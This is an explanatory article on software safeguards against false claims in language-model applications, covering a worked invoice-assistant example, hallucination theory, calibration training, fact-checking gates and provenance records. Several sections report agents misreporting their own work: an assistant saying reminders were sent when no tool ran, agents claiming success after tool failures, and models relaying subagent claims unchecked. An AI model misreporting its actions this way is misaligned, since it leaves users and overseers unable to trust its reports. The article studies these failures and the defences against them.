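# System-level safeguards for factual reliability in language model applications

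## How false statements arise in an application and where they can be stopped

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given input is likely to continue, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Most people use such a model through an application, which surrounds it with ordinary software. This software assembles the model's input, looks up documents, runs searches and database queries the model generates, shows the answer to a user and sometimes writes results into records that other people consult later. System-level safeguards for factual reliability are controls in this software meant to keep false claims (a claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own) away from users and records, whichever model the application uses. The other approach is to train the model itself so that its stated confidence better matches how often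 it is right.

Factual reliability in this sense concerns errors that nobody tries to cause, which excludes cases where someone plants instructions in a document, forges a database response or otherwise tries to trick the model. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that work towards a goal over many steps, usually with tools), also covers only failures that need no attacker. Security has its own literature, though some mechanisms serve both security and reliability.

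### One request, step by step

Suppose someone in a company's finance team asks an AI accounts assistant how many invoices are overdue and what they total, and also asks it to chase payment.

The request goes first to the runtime, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, executes its tool calls and handles its output. The runtime combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. A control at this stage can reject or rewrite the request, but there is little to catch yet apart from a mistaken premise in the question.

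In many applications, the runtime then searches a collection of contracts, manuals or old correspondence for passages that match the request, and adds the best matches to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model access to text that is newer than its training data or private to the company. In the invoice case, it would supply the contract terms on late payment. RAG does not guarantee a correct answer, because the search may return the wrong passage and the model may ignore or misstate the right one. A control between the search and the model can remove passages that are outdated or irrelevant.

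To get the invoices themselves, the model needs a tool call, a structured request for the runtime to run a program and return the result. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the exchange as a loop. The runtime sends the conversation and the list of tools. The model responds with the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance a ledger query for unpaid invoices past their due date. The runtime runs the query and sends the output back with everything that came before. The model then either calls another tool or writes its answer, which ends the loop. Controls can inspect the arguments before the query runs and the result before it reaches the model.

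Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers, in which case the application reads an account of what ran instead of running the tool itself. The loop can also stop for reasons other than success. When a server-side loop reaches its iteration limit, the response includes a marker for a paused turn, and Anthropic warns that the work is then incomplete. An application that doesn't check for this marker will treat the incomplete work as finished.

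After the model drafts an answer, a control can check the draft against the evidence before the user sees it. A gate can also control which of the model's changes are saved to the application's committed state, which consists of the stored records that the application and its users treat as true. These records can include the ledger, the customer file, and any notes the assistant keeps for itself between conversations.

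Existing products cover most of this route. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a library of such controls, lists controls for user input, retrieved passages, the course of the conversation, tool calls and model output. It notes that developers mostly use the input and output controls. The tool controls can run before or after an action, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. Neither document lists a separate category for changes to stored records, so a change to the ledger is treated as a tool call. This leaves a gap because a check that the call is well formed and permitted will accept an update that meets both conditions but is false.

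### The reply

The company's ledger holds 143 overdue invoices worth 131,560 euros. The invoice tool returns only the first 20, worth 18,400 euros. The assistant replies that 20 invoices are overdue, totalling 14,800 euros, that reminders were sent and all the invoices are marked as chased, and that the terms allow a late fee after 14 days. Each of these claims is wrong or relies on something wrong, for a different reason.

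| In the reply | In fact | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 invoices are overdue | 143 are overdue; the tool returned the first 20 | Correct reading of bad evidence |
| They total 14,800 euros | The 20 total 18,400 euros; all 143 total 131,560 | Misreading of supplied evidence |
| Reminders were sent | The model never called the tool that sends them | Report of an action that never happened |
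| All are marked as chased | The 20 do carry that status in the ledger, and nobody has chased them | Error saved and later reused |
| A late fee applies after 14 days | The terms set 30 days; the runtime never retrieved them | False statement from the model's memory |

A reader who does not have the ledger open will see nothing odd in the reply. But 123 invoices worth 113,160 euros are no longer visible, and the wrong status will remain after the conversation ends.

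### Five ways to be wrong

The 14-day fee came from the model's memory, meaning what its parameters retained from training. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) calls this extrinsic hallucination, the established term for content that conflicts with checkable facts outside the conversation. Intrinsic hallucination is content that conflicts with the model's input. The total of 14,800 is an example, because the tool's output supported 18,400 and the model swapped two digits. The two errors need different remedies. Putting the contract into the input would probably have helped with the fee, but the model already had the invoice amounts and still got the total wrong.

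Some evidence on how far the surrounding software can shift either sort of error comes from law. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated errors about the law, such as citing a statute that does not exist, from procedural errors, which cover planning, memory, wrong tool calls and misread tool output. They ran the same models with the same tools under three frameworks, the software that organises a model's planning and tool use. GPT-5.4 made at least one error about the law in about 90% of runs under all three. Its procedural errors varied more, appearing in 46% of runs under LawThinker, 60% under ReAct and 67% under Plan-and-Execute.

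The other models' results don't support the conclusion that better software reduces procedural errors but not errors of knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's procedural error rate stayed between 62% and 64% throughout, and the smallest Qwen model did worst under the framework that suited GPT-5.4 best. The error rates themselves also call for great caution. For questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts, and a language model did the judging. Error rates in ordinary legal work would differ from those on these deliberately hard cases.

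The claim about reminders is different because it concerns the system's own actions rather than facts about the world. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes two errors of this kind. An agent may say that a task is complete despite evidence that it is not, or it may report an action that does not appear in the trace, the log of its steps. The invoice assistant made the second error. *HINTBench* gives examples of the first, in which an email tool returns a sending failure and the agent tells the user that the email went out, or three of five files upload and the agent reports that all five did. An earlier survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), groups such claims under "execution hallucinations".

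The right software could easily refute an agent's false claim that it completed its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a claim conflicts with the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context, whereas judging a hallucination requires the input or knowledge of the world. Yet the failure persists in recent models. The same paper notes that the system cards released with Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding work. The failure may have taken so long to surface partly because of how researchers measured agents. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) observes that the usual tool-use benchmarks give an invented tool result and a truthful report of failure the same score whenever both end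 in an incorrect answer.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of user-reported failures, counts 679 cases in which an agent misreported its own actions, 10.3% of the total. In one case, an agent reported that it had finished a set of 15 files, but the user later found one it had not updated. Misrepresented references account for 52 cases, or 0.8%. These shares depend on what users notice and report, so they are a poor guide to how often agents make either error. A missing file change is easier to notice because it tends to break something eventually, while an invented reference can stay in a document for years.

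The count of 20 is harder to fault, because the model correctly counted the 20 invoices the tool returned. In evidence checking, this claim is called supported, meaning that it follows from the evidence cited for it, but it is false because that evidence is incomplete. Any control that compares the answer with the tool's output will pass it. The same thing happens when one agent accepts another's claims without checking them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is a helper to which the main agent hands part of a task. If the subagent is wrong, the main agent can summarise its report accurately and still mislead the user.

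The word "chased" remains in the ledger. The assistant's statement matches the ledger, but the ledger is wrong. If someone asks next week which invoices still need a reminder, the tool will leave out the 20, and the model will accurately report that result. The saved error thus becomes bad evidence for the next run, where it looks like any other entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. Its example of a false item in memory that causes an action but supports nothing applies here. An ordinary log of the run would show that the assistant read the status field and acted on it, but not that the field was wrong.

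Several failures can also affect the same answer. Even if the model had added up its 20 invoices correctly, the total would still have been 113,160 euros short, and a reviewer who caught the swapped digits might well have stopped checking.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its first draft national AI policy because the reference list contained works that do not exist. CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, a Reuters report, says the draft proposed a National AI Commission, an ethics board, a regulator, and tax breaks and grants for companies. Cabinet had approved it for public comment, and the Government Gazette published it on 10 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, reports that communications minister Solly Malatsi confirmed the fictitious sources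 and withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper verification.

At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft national AI policy were fictitious, and people outside the government discovered this. An organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Malatsi, on 24 April, and the news site News24 published its own findings the next day, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reprints entries from the complaint, and they look normal, with authors, a year, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The only way to catch them was to look them up, and nobody in the government did. Malatsi told Parliament that his office had not verified each reference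 and that his department had no internal system for catching undeclared AI use, ITWeb reported. In a later interview, quoted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, he said his office had gone over the substance closely and taken the references as given.

The department suspended two officials, and the Department of Home Affairs suspended two others in connection with AI-generated sources, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026). The replacement policy has been delayed repeatedly. In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, but it now aims to get the draft to Cabinet by March 2027. iAfrica's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* reports that Cabinet approval would only open another round of public comment. It also reports that the World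 Bank left South Africa off its map of countries with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal.

It is unclear which of the five failures occurred. A model may have invented the references from memory, as the suspended officials acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the text. But in May the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. If so, the drafters may have accurately copied references that were already false. Moonstone reported that when asked whether the fictitious references in the policy came from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still open. In either case, the error entered an official publication that readers had good reason to trust. A month after the withdrawal, the department was still working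 out where six lines of the bibliography had come from, even though it had access to the draft, the source material and the drafters.

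## What calibrated answers can and cannot assure

Of the five errors in the invoice reply, better training could most plausibly have prevented the 14-day late fee, which came from the model's memory. "I don't know" would have served the finance team better. A calibrated model attaches a confidence to each answer, and a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. It can then abstain (decline to answer) whenever its confidence is too low for the task.

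Most models don't reliably give calibrated answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. They argue that early training produces such errors and that the tests developers use afterwards reward them.

### Errors from error-free text

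In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust a model to assign the highest possible probability to a huge body of text. The result is a base model. False statements in the text will influence the model, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will generate errors even if every training sentence is true.

The argument compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. Any base model can judge validity because it assigns a probability to every text. It can accept a statement if the statement's probability is above some cutoff and reject it otherwise. A model that wrote almost only valid statements would therefore also be good at judging validity. So when valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones, a base model must also make errors when it writes.

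To make this precise, take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. The training text follows a distribution p that contains only valid texts, and the base model has its own distribution p̂. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ is in E. The marker's exam is half training text and half errors picked at random from E. The marker accepts a text when p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and err_iiv ("iiv" for "is it valid?") is the share of the exam it gets wrong. The bound is

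$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts the marker accepts and the share of training text the marker accepts.

The marker accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted share of E can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of those accepted errors. The rejected share of valid training text equals, up to δ, the probability that the model writes something the marker would reject. Such text is either a rejected error or one of at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the bounds on these two shares gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the stated bound. The factor of 2 arises because each half of the exam counts for half the mark.

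A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. If the marker gets 10% of the exam wrong and δ is 0.01, the model errs at least 18.5% of the time. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, no marker can do better than chance, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches 1.

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also prove that a base model's error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some corrections. One correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a million examples, the corrections reduce the guaranteed error rate from 20% to less than 8%.

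Pretraining keeps δ small almost automatically, because it maximises the probability of the training text. If the model gave the accepted set too little probability, it could make the training text more probable by multiplying the probability of everything in that set by the same factor and rescaling so that the total is one. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment ends up with δ near zero.

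Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. It never errs, but its output looks nothing like ordinary text, so its δ is large. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also concludes that hallucination is avoidable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Calibration in the sense of a small δ means only that a model imitates a body of text well at one cutoff, while a user wants to know how often answers given with 90% confidence are right. Further training can make a model worse at imitating text while making its confidence in its answers more accurate.

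### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers refine the model and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way.

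Ranking models by accuracy can therefore favour the less reliable one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), the later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

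Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has the expected score

$$p \;-\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the preprint prints 2 here, a slip). At a confidence of 0.8, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and at 0.7 it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

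| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 0.7 confidence | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The row for t = 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues also want benchmarks to state the threshold in the question. If the penalty is hidden, it determines whether a cautious model scores higher than one that guesses more often. If the model's input includes the penalty, one model can score highest at every threshold by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and anyone can audit it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

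### Training on the rule

Turning the scoring rule into a training reward is harder than it looks. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first used the rule directly as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely. Each prompt included a random threshold t. The model became more cautious overall, but its abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold. It abstained even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often did worse there than a model with ordinary training.

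The better method removes the threshold from the prompt. The model writes a confidence p next to its answer, and a simple rule outside the model abstains if p is below t. The reward is the scoring rule, rescaled and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives 2p·v − p², where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest at p = q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. At p = q the expected reward is q², so being right more often also raises it.

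Wu and colleagues measured the ratio of right to wrong answers among those a model gives, and how much that ratio grows, on a log scale, when the model may abstain. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics benchmark, the gain was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2 for their model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The gain compares each model with itself, so it does not show that the small model gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had no training on factual questions and got far fewer answers right. So calibration can carry over from mathematics to general facts, even when a model knows rather few of those facts.

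Results on factual questions with a modest training budget are less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-14B, in twelve such runs, varying how they applied the penalty. No variation gave a consistent gain, and the direction of the difference changed between runs. They suggest this may be because the training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If all the responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and the comparison cancels it out. The model gets a direct signal about the threshold only when the responses include both answers and abstentions.

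### Error rates in recent models

In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring in the prompt. All four abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

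In a test of a simple fix, each of four models answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The fix lowered scores under ordinary accuracy grading, because it sometimes suppressed a right answer. It raised scores for all four models when the penalty for wrong answers was stated, which supports the claim that grading has discouraged developers from adopting fixes they already have.

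The independent benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also gives a wrong guess a lower score than an abstention. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Scores range from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score when the benchmark launched in November 2025 was only 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus.

The site Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached a record 57% accuracy on this benchmark with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate would make sense as a share of the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, since it is too high to be a share of all questions. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered roughly 38% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%, so it was more accurate than its predecessors but still almost never declined to answer. These figures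 are second-hand, and later models may behave differently. The benchmark also uses questions chosen to be hard for frontier models and to need no documents or tools, so it is a poor guide to the error rate in an application that supplies the right contract.

### What calibration leaves open

Suppose training succeeds completely and the assistant writes a supplier report with 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. For the whole report to have a 95% chance of being free of errors, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right. Real claims are seldom independent. When several rest on the same misread document, the errors cluster in fewer reports, so more reports have no errors, but the average is still one error per report.

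Abstention doesn't help much here if it applies to the whole text. Kalai and colleagues count any response containing a falsehood as an error, so the report has a confidence of 0.36. At a threshold of 0.75, the assistant should withhold all of it, including the 19 claims that are, on average, right. Wu and colleagues tried a finer version in which the model writes out its full solution with a confidence for each step, and the user interface highlights the doubtful steps. The gain of 0.183 on their log scale, against 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was well short of the 0.806 for withholding whole answers.

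Calibration describes a group of answers and doesn't identify which ones are wrong. A model that gets 60% of questions right and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, took the probability it gave to "True", and fitted a simple curve to bring these probabilities into line with how often the answers were right. The average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.314 to 0.189. But the curve didn't change how the answers ranked by probability, so the probabilities were no better than before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

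Calibration also depends on the group of questions used to fit it. Terven and colleagues fitted their curve on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, NQ-Open. They released only answers with an estimated chance of at least 65% of being right, but 63% of those were marked wrong. Some of these were right answers that the automatic grader had rejected for their wording, as a human review of a sample found. The error rate is still far above the 35% maximum implied by the estimates. Similarly, a company that calibrates its assistant on last year's invoices can't assume that the estimates will hold for a new supplier with different paperwork.

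Calibrated answers help even less with other errors in the invoice reply. Even if the assistant's claims to have sent reminders are right 95% of the time, that figure doesn't show whether this set went out. Attaching 90% confidence to the status "chased" doesn't keep it out of the ledger, which has no column for recording uncertainty. High confidence in the count of 20 overdue invoices would even have been reasonable, given what the tool returned. Kalai and colleagues deliberately exclude errors that can't be judged from the prompt and response alone.

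### Incentives or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, always computes a next word, and they argue that it has no internal way to withhold a statement. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true. On this view, "I don't know" is another learned phrase. Penalties can make it more frequent but can't make it appear in the right places, because the model has no representation of what it doesn't know. They conclude that only external validation can end hallucination.

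Their evidence comes from an experiment they had published a month earlier. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built a gate between a model and its user. Behind the gate is a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as "Colorado River, traverses, Colorado". Theirs held 118,047 such triples about rivers in the United States, mostly from DBpedia, a structured extract of Wikipedia. For each question the system

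1. retrieves the relevant part of the graph and gives it to the model,
2. lets the model write an answer,
3. extracts the claims in the answer as triples,
4. looks up each triple in the graph and tests it against seven rules, for example that a river's source must lie higher than its mouth,
5. releases the answer if every triple passes, and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know".

The system also logs which facts and rules led to the decision. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% of the river questions correctly. It reached 89.5% with ordinary retrieval and 89.1% with the gate. Ordinary retrieval could not abstain, so the remaining tenth of its answers were wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov report no wrong answers with the gate, either on these questions or on 595 others about which philosophers influenced which. If that holds, the gate replaced false statements with "I don't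 know" in about a tenth of all answers and lost almost no correct ones, which would be a very good result.

The paper's perfect score on its headline measure, abstention precision, follows from the system's design. The measure is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and the paper counts an abstention as appropriate when the graph does not contain the claim or the claim breaks a rule. Those are the same conditions that make the gate abstain. Similarly, "no false answers" means that no answers go beyond the graph. A language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly missing river names and measurements. If the model supplied a wrong length, the gate releases that length and blocks the right one. A fair test would have checked the answers against facts about the rivers themselves.

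Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge several other limits. Their evaluation assumes that extracting claims from text never fails. They ran each condition once, and the number of questions varied between conditions. The rules caught only half of the claims that violated them. The gate can't combine several facts into an inference, and it can't prompt the user to clarify an ambiguous name such as "Colorado".

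The experiment also doesn't test the proposal it is meant to refute. The comparison model was Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Ackermann and Emanuilov fine-tuned on examples with "I don't know" in place of wrong answers. Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, a poor result for this kind of fine-tuning. But the training didn't penalize wrong answers and the model was never given a threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on the scoring rule would have done on the same rivers.

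Measurements contradict the stronger claim that transformers carry no usable uncertainty. Terven and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong TriviaQA answers. Before any additional training, the model's own estimate of correctness ranked the right answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They then trained a copy of the model as a selector, which estimates whether an answer is correct from only the question and the proposed answer. The selector ranked the right answer higher 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% on NQ-Open, a dataset it had never trained on. It is itself a transformer and uses no outside source. An estimate that sorts right answers from wrong ones is useful for deciding which to release, even if, as Ackermann and Emanuilov insist, it measures statistical precedent and has nothing to do with knowledge. Their argument still holds in that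 the sorting is imperfect, so no training of this kind can promise zero errors.

Kalai and colleagues, however, argue that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search returns nothing or gives ambiguous results, right-or-wrong grading still rewards the model for guessing, and searching doesn't prevent calculation errors such as the one in the invoice total. This is correct about the model, but it applies less to a system that blocks any output its data doesn't support, because a guess then gets through only if it happens to match the data.

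The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Kalai's program that never hallucinates gives answers from a fixed list and returns "I don't know" for everything else, so it is in effect a small Licensing Oracle. Both avoid errors by limiting what the system can talk about, and both are only as good as the list. Most of what people ask an assistant lies outside any such list, and for those questions calibrated confidence is often the best signal available.

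### Choosing what to check

External checks take time and money, and confidence can help decide which claims to check. Suppose a check costs c, an uncaught error costs L, and the check catches every error. Checking a claim with confidence p is then worth it when (1 − p)·L is greater than c. If a check costs 10 cents and a wrong late fee in a customer letter costs 20 euros to correct, the runtime should check every such claim with a confidence below 99.5%. For an internal note where an error costs one euro, it can skip the check for claims above 90%. A check that misses some errors is worth less, so the confidence below which it is worth paying for is lower.

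On TriviaQA, Terven and colleagues released about 20 of every 100 answers when they used the model's own calibrated estimate, and 31 when they used the trained selector. In both cases, between four and five of the released answers were wrong. They withheld the others, but an application could send those to an external check. With the selector, it would then need 11 fewer checks per 100 questions and let through about the same number of errors.

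More careful thresholds don't remove errors made with high confidence, and asking the model twice doesn't catch them if it makes the same mistake both times. Some outputs should therefore be checked regardless of confidence. The runtime can easily look up whether a tool ran every time, and a change to the ledger can do so much damage that even 97% confidence doesn't justify skipping the check. The runtime should also send a random sample of high-confidence answers to be checked. Otherwise, when the questions change as they did between TriviaQA and NQ-Open, nobody will notice that answers given with 65% confidence are now probably wrong.

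## Recording where each claim came from

Checking a claim takes less work when someone has already recorded where it came from. Otherwise, the search can take weeks, as it did with South Africa's fictitious references. A provenance record links a claim or value to the source, version and processing steps it came from. The runtime is the natural place to create this record because it builds the model's input, so it has a list of every document the model received.

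A useful record includes the claim, its source, the source's version, the location within it, the time of retrieval and the processing steps between source and claim. Without the version, a link to "the contract" may open an amended text that the model never received. The location lets a reviewer check the claim without searching the whole document. The time matters most for data that changes, since the same ledger query can return different rows on Monday and Friday. The processing steps matter because they can also introduce errors, for instance when a scanner turns a 3 into an 8 or a program cuts a passage off just before the word "unless".

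### A common vocabulary

Programs that exchange such records need to describe them in the same way. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published W3C PROV, a general model for this. It has three basic terms. An entity is an item such as a contract, a passage or a claim. An activity, such as a search, happens over a period of time and uses some entities and generates others. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, which is a broader sense of "agent" than the one used so far. PROV can also record that one entity derives from another, revises it or invalidates it.

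The table shows the record for the invoice assistant's late-fee claim beside the one the claim could have had if the runtime had retrieved the contract. The contract details are made up.

| Field | PROV term | The reply as given | With the contract retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Entity | A late fee applies after 14 days | A late fee applies after 30 days |
| Source | Entity | None | Customer contract |
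| Version | Property of the source | None | Second amendment, 3 March 2026 |
| Location | Property of the source | None | Clause 8.2, first sentence |
| Time of retrieval | Time of an activity | None | 7 October 2026, 09:14 |
| Processing steps | Activities | Model drafted the sentence | Program extracted the text; search returned clause 8.2; model drafted the sentence |
| Responsible | Agents | The model | Extraction program, search program, model |
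| Does the source support the claim? | No PROV term | Nothing to compare | Yes, according to a verifier |

A reviewer can see at once from the empty fields in the third column that the 14 days came from the model's memory. The runtime can fill in that column from its own log, which contains no retrieval of the contract, so no judgment is needed.

PROV describes how things came about, so it has no term for the last row. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues add two relations, "support" and "contradict", for comparing what two texts say. They also label each link by its origin. The runtime logs some links, such as a search returning clause 8.2. A person or a second model judges others afterwards, such as whether the clause supports the claim. The model declares the rest, such as the citations in a generated answer, and Wang and colleagues rank these declared links as the weakest.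 Without these labels, a model's guess has the same standing in the record as a log entry.

### One record per answer, per claim or per value

The simplest option is one record for the whole answer, listing everything the runtime supplied. For the invoice reply, that list would contain one ledger query. The record takes almost no work to produce, but it makes all five claims, including the one about the late fee, appear to come from the ledger.

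Keeping a separate record for each claim exposes the late fee, because its source field is empty. But a person or program must first split the reply into claims, and may do so incorrectly. For example, "Reminders were sent and all the invoices are marked as chased" contains two claims with different sources, and a careless split would record the ledger as the source of both.

A record per value links each number or date to the field it came from. The total of 14,800 euros would link to 20 invoice amounts and the addition that produced it. The runtime can repeat the addition, get 18,400 and catch the swapped digits. This is the most precise kind of record, but it doesn't cover a claim without a value, such as the one about reminders. Wang and colleagues suggest matching the record's level of detail to the risk. A low-risk question-answering system may need only a record per claim, made afterward,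 while a tool call with serious consequences may need one for each parameter, made as the call runs.

The list of search results for each answer is worth keeping even alongside a more detailed record. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of chatbots' claims had support in search results that the answers never cited. If the runtime stores every result rather than only the citations, a later check can find the sources for these claims, which would otherwise look unsupported.

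### Three ways a citation fails

If an application keeps only the citations its model writes, what a reviewer can trace depends on the quality of those citations. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which presents an agent for sustainable finance, sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The source must be among the retrieved documents, support the claim, and have influenced it. A control that catches citations failing one condition may miss those failing another.

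The most basic failure is citing a source that doesn't exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every bibliographic detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it answered only about half the time. If its rate was the 10.2%, about a fifth of the references it gave were fabricated. Models seldom repeated fakes already in circulation, so a list of known fakes would catch few new ones, and the runtime has to look up each reference.

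Other audits found equally wide ranges of fabrication rates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models, and *GhostCite* (2026) from 14.23% to 94.93% across 13. Web search does not reliably prevent fabrication. *GhostCite* found that it had no consistent effect, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found fabricated citations from models that could search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 fabricated citations in 14 published papers on computing education. At the SIGCSE TS conference, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

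A lookup doesn't help when the source is real but doesn't support the claim. The best-known early measurement is in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), for which Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search databases of real cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates include errors other than bad citations.

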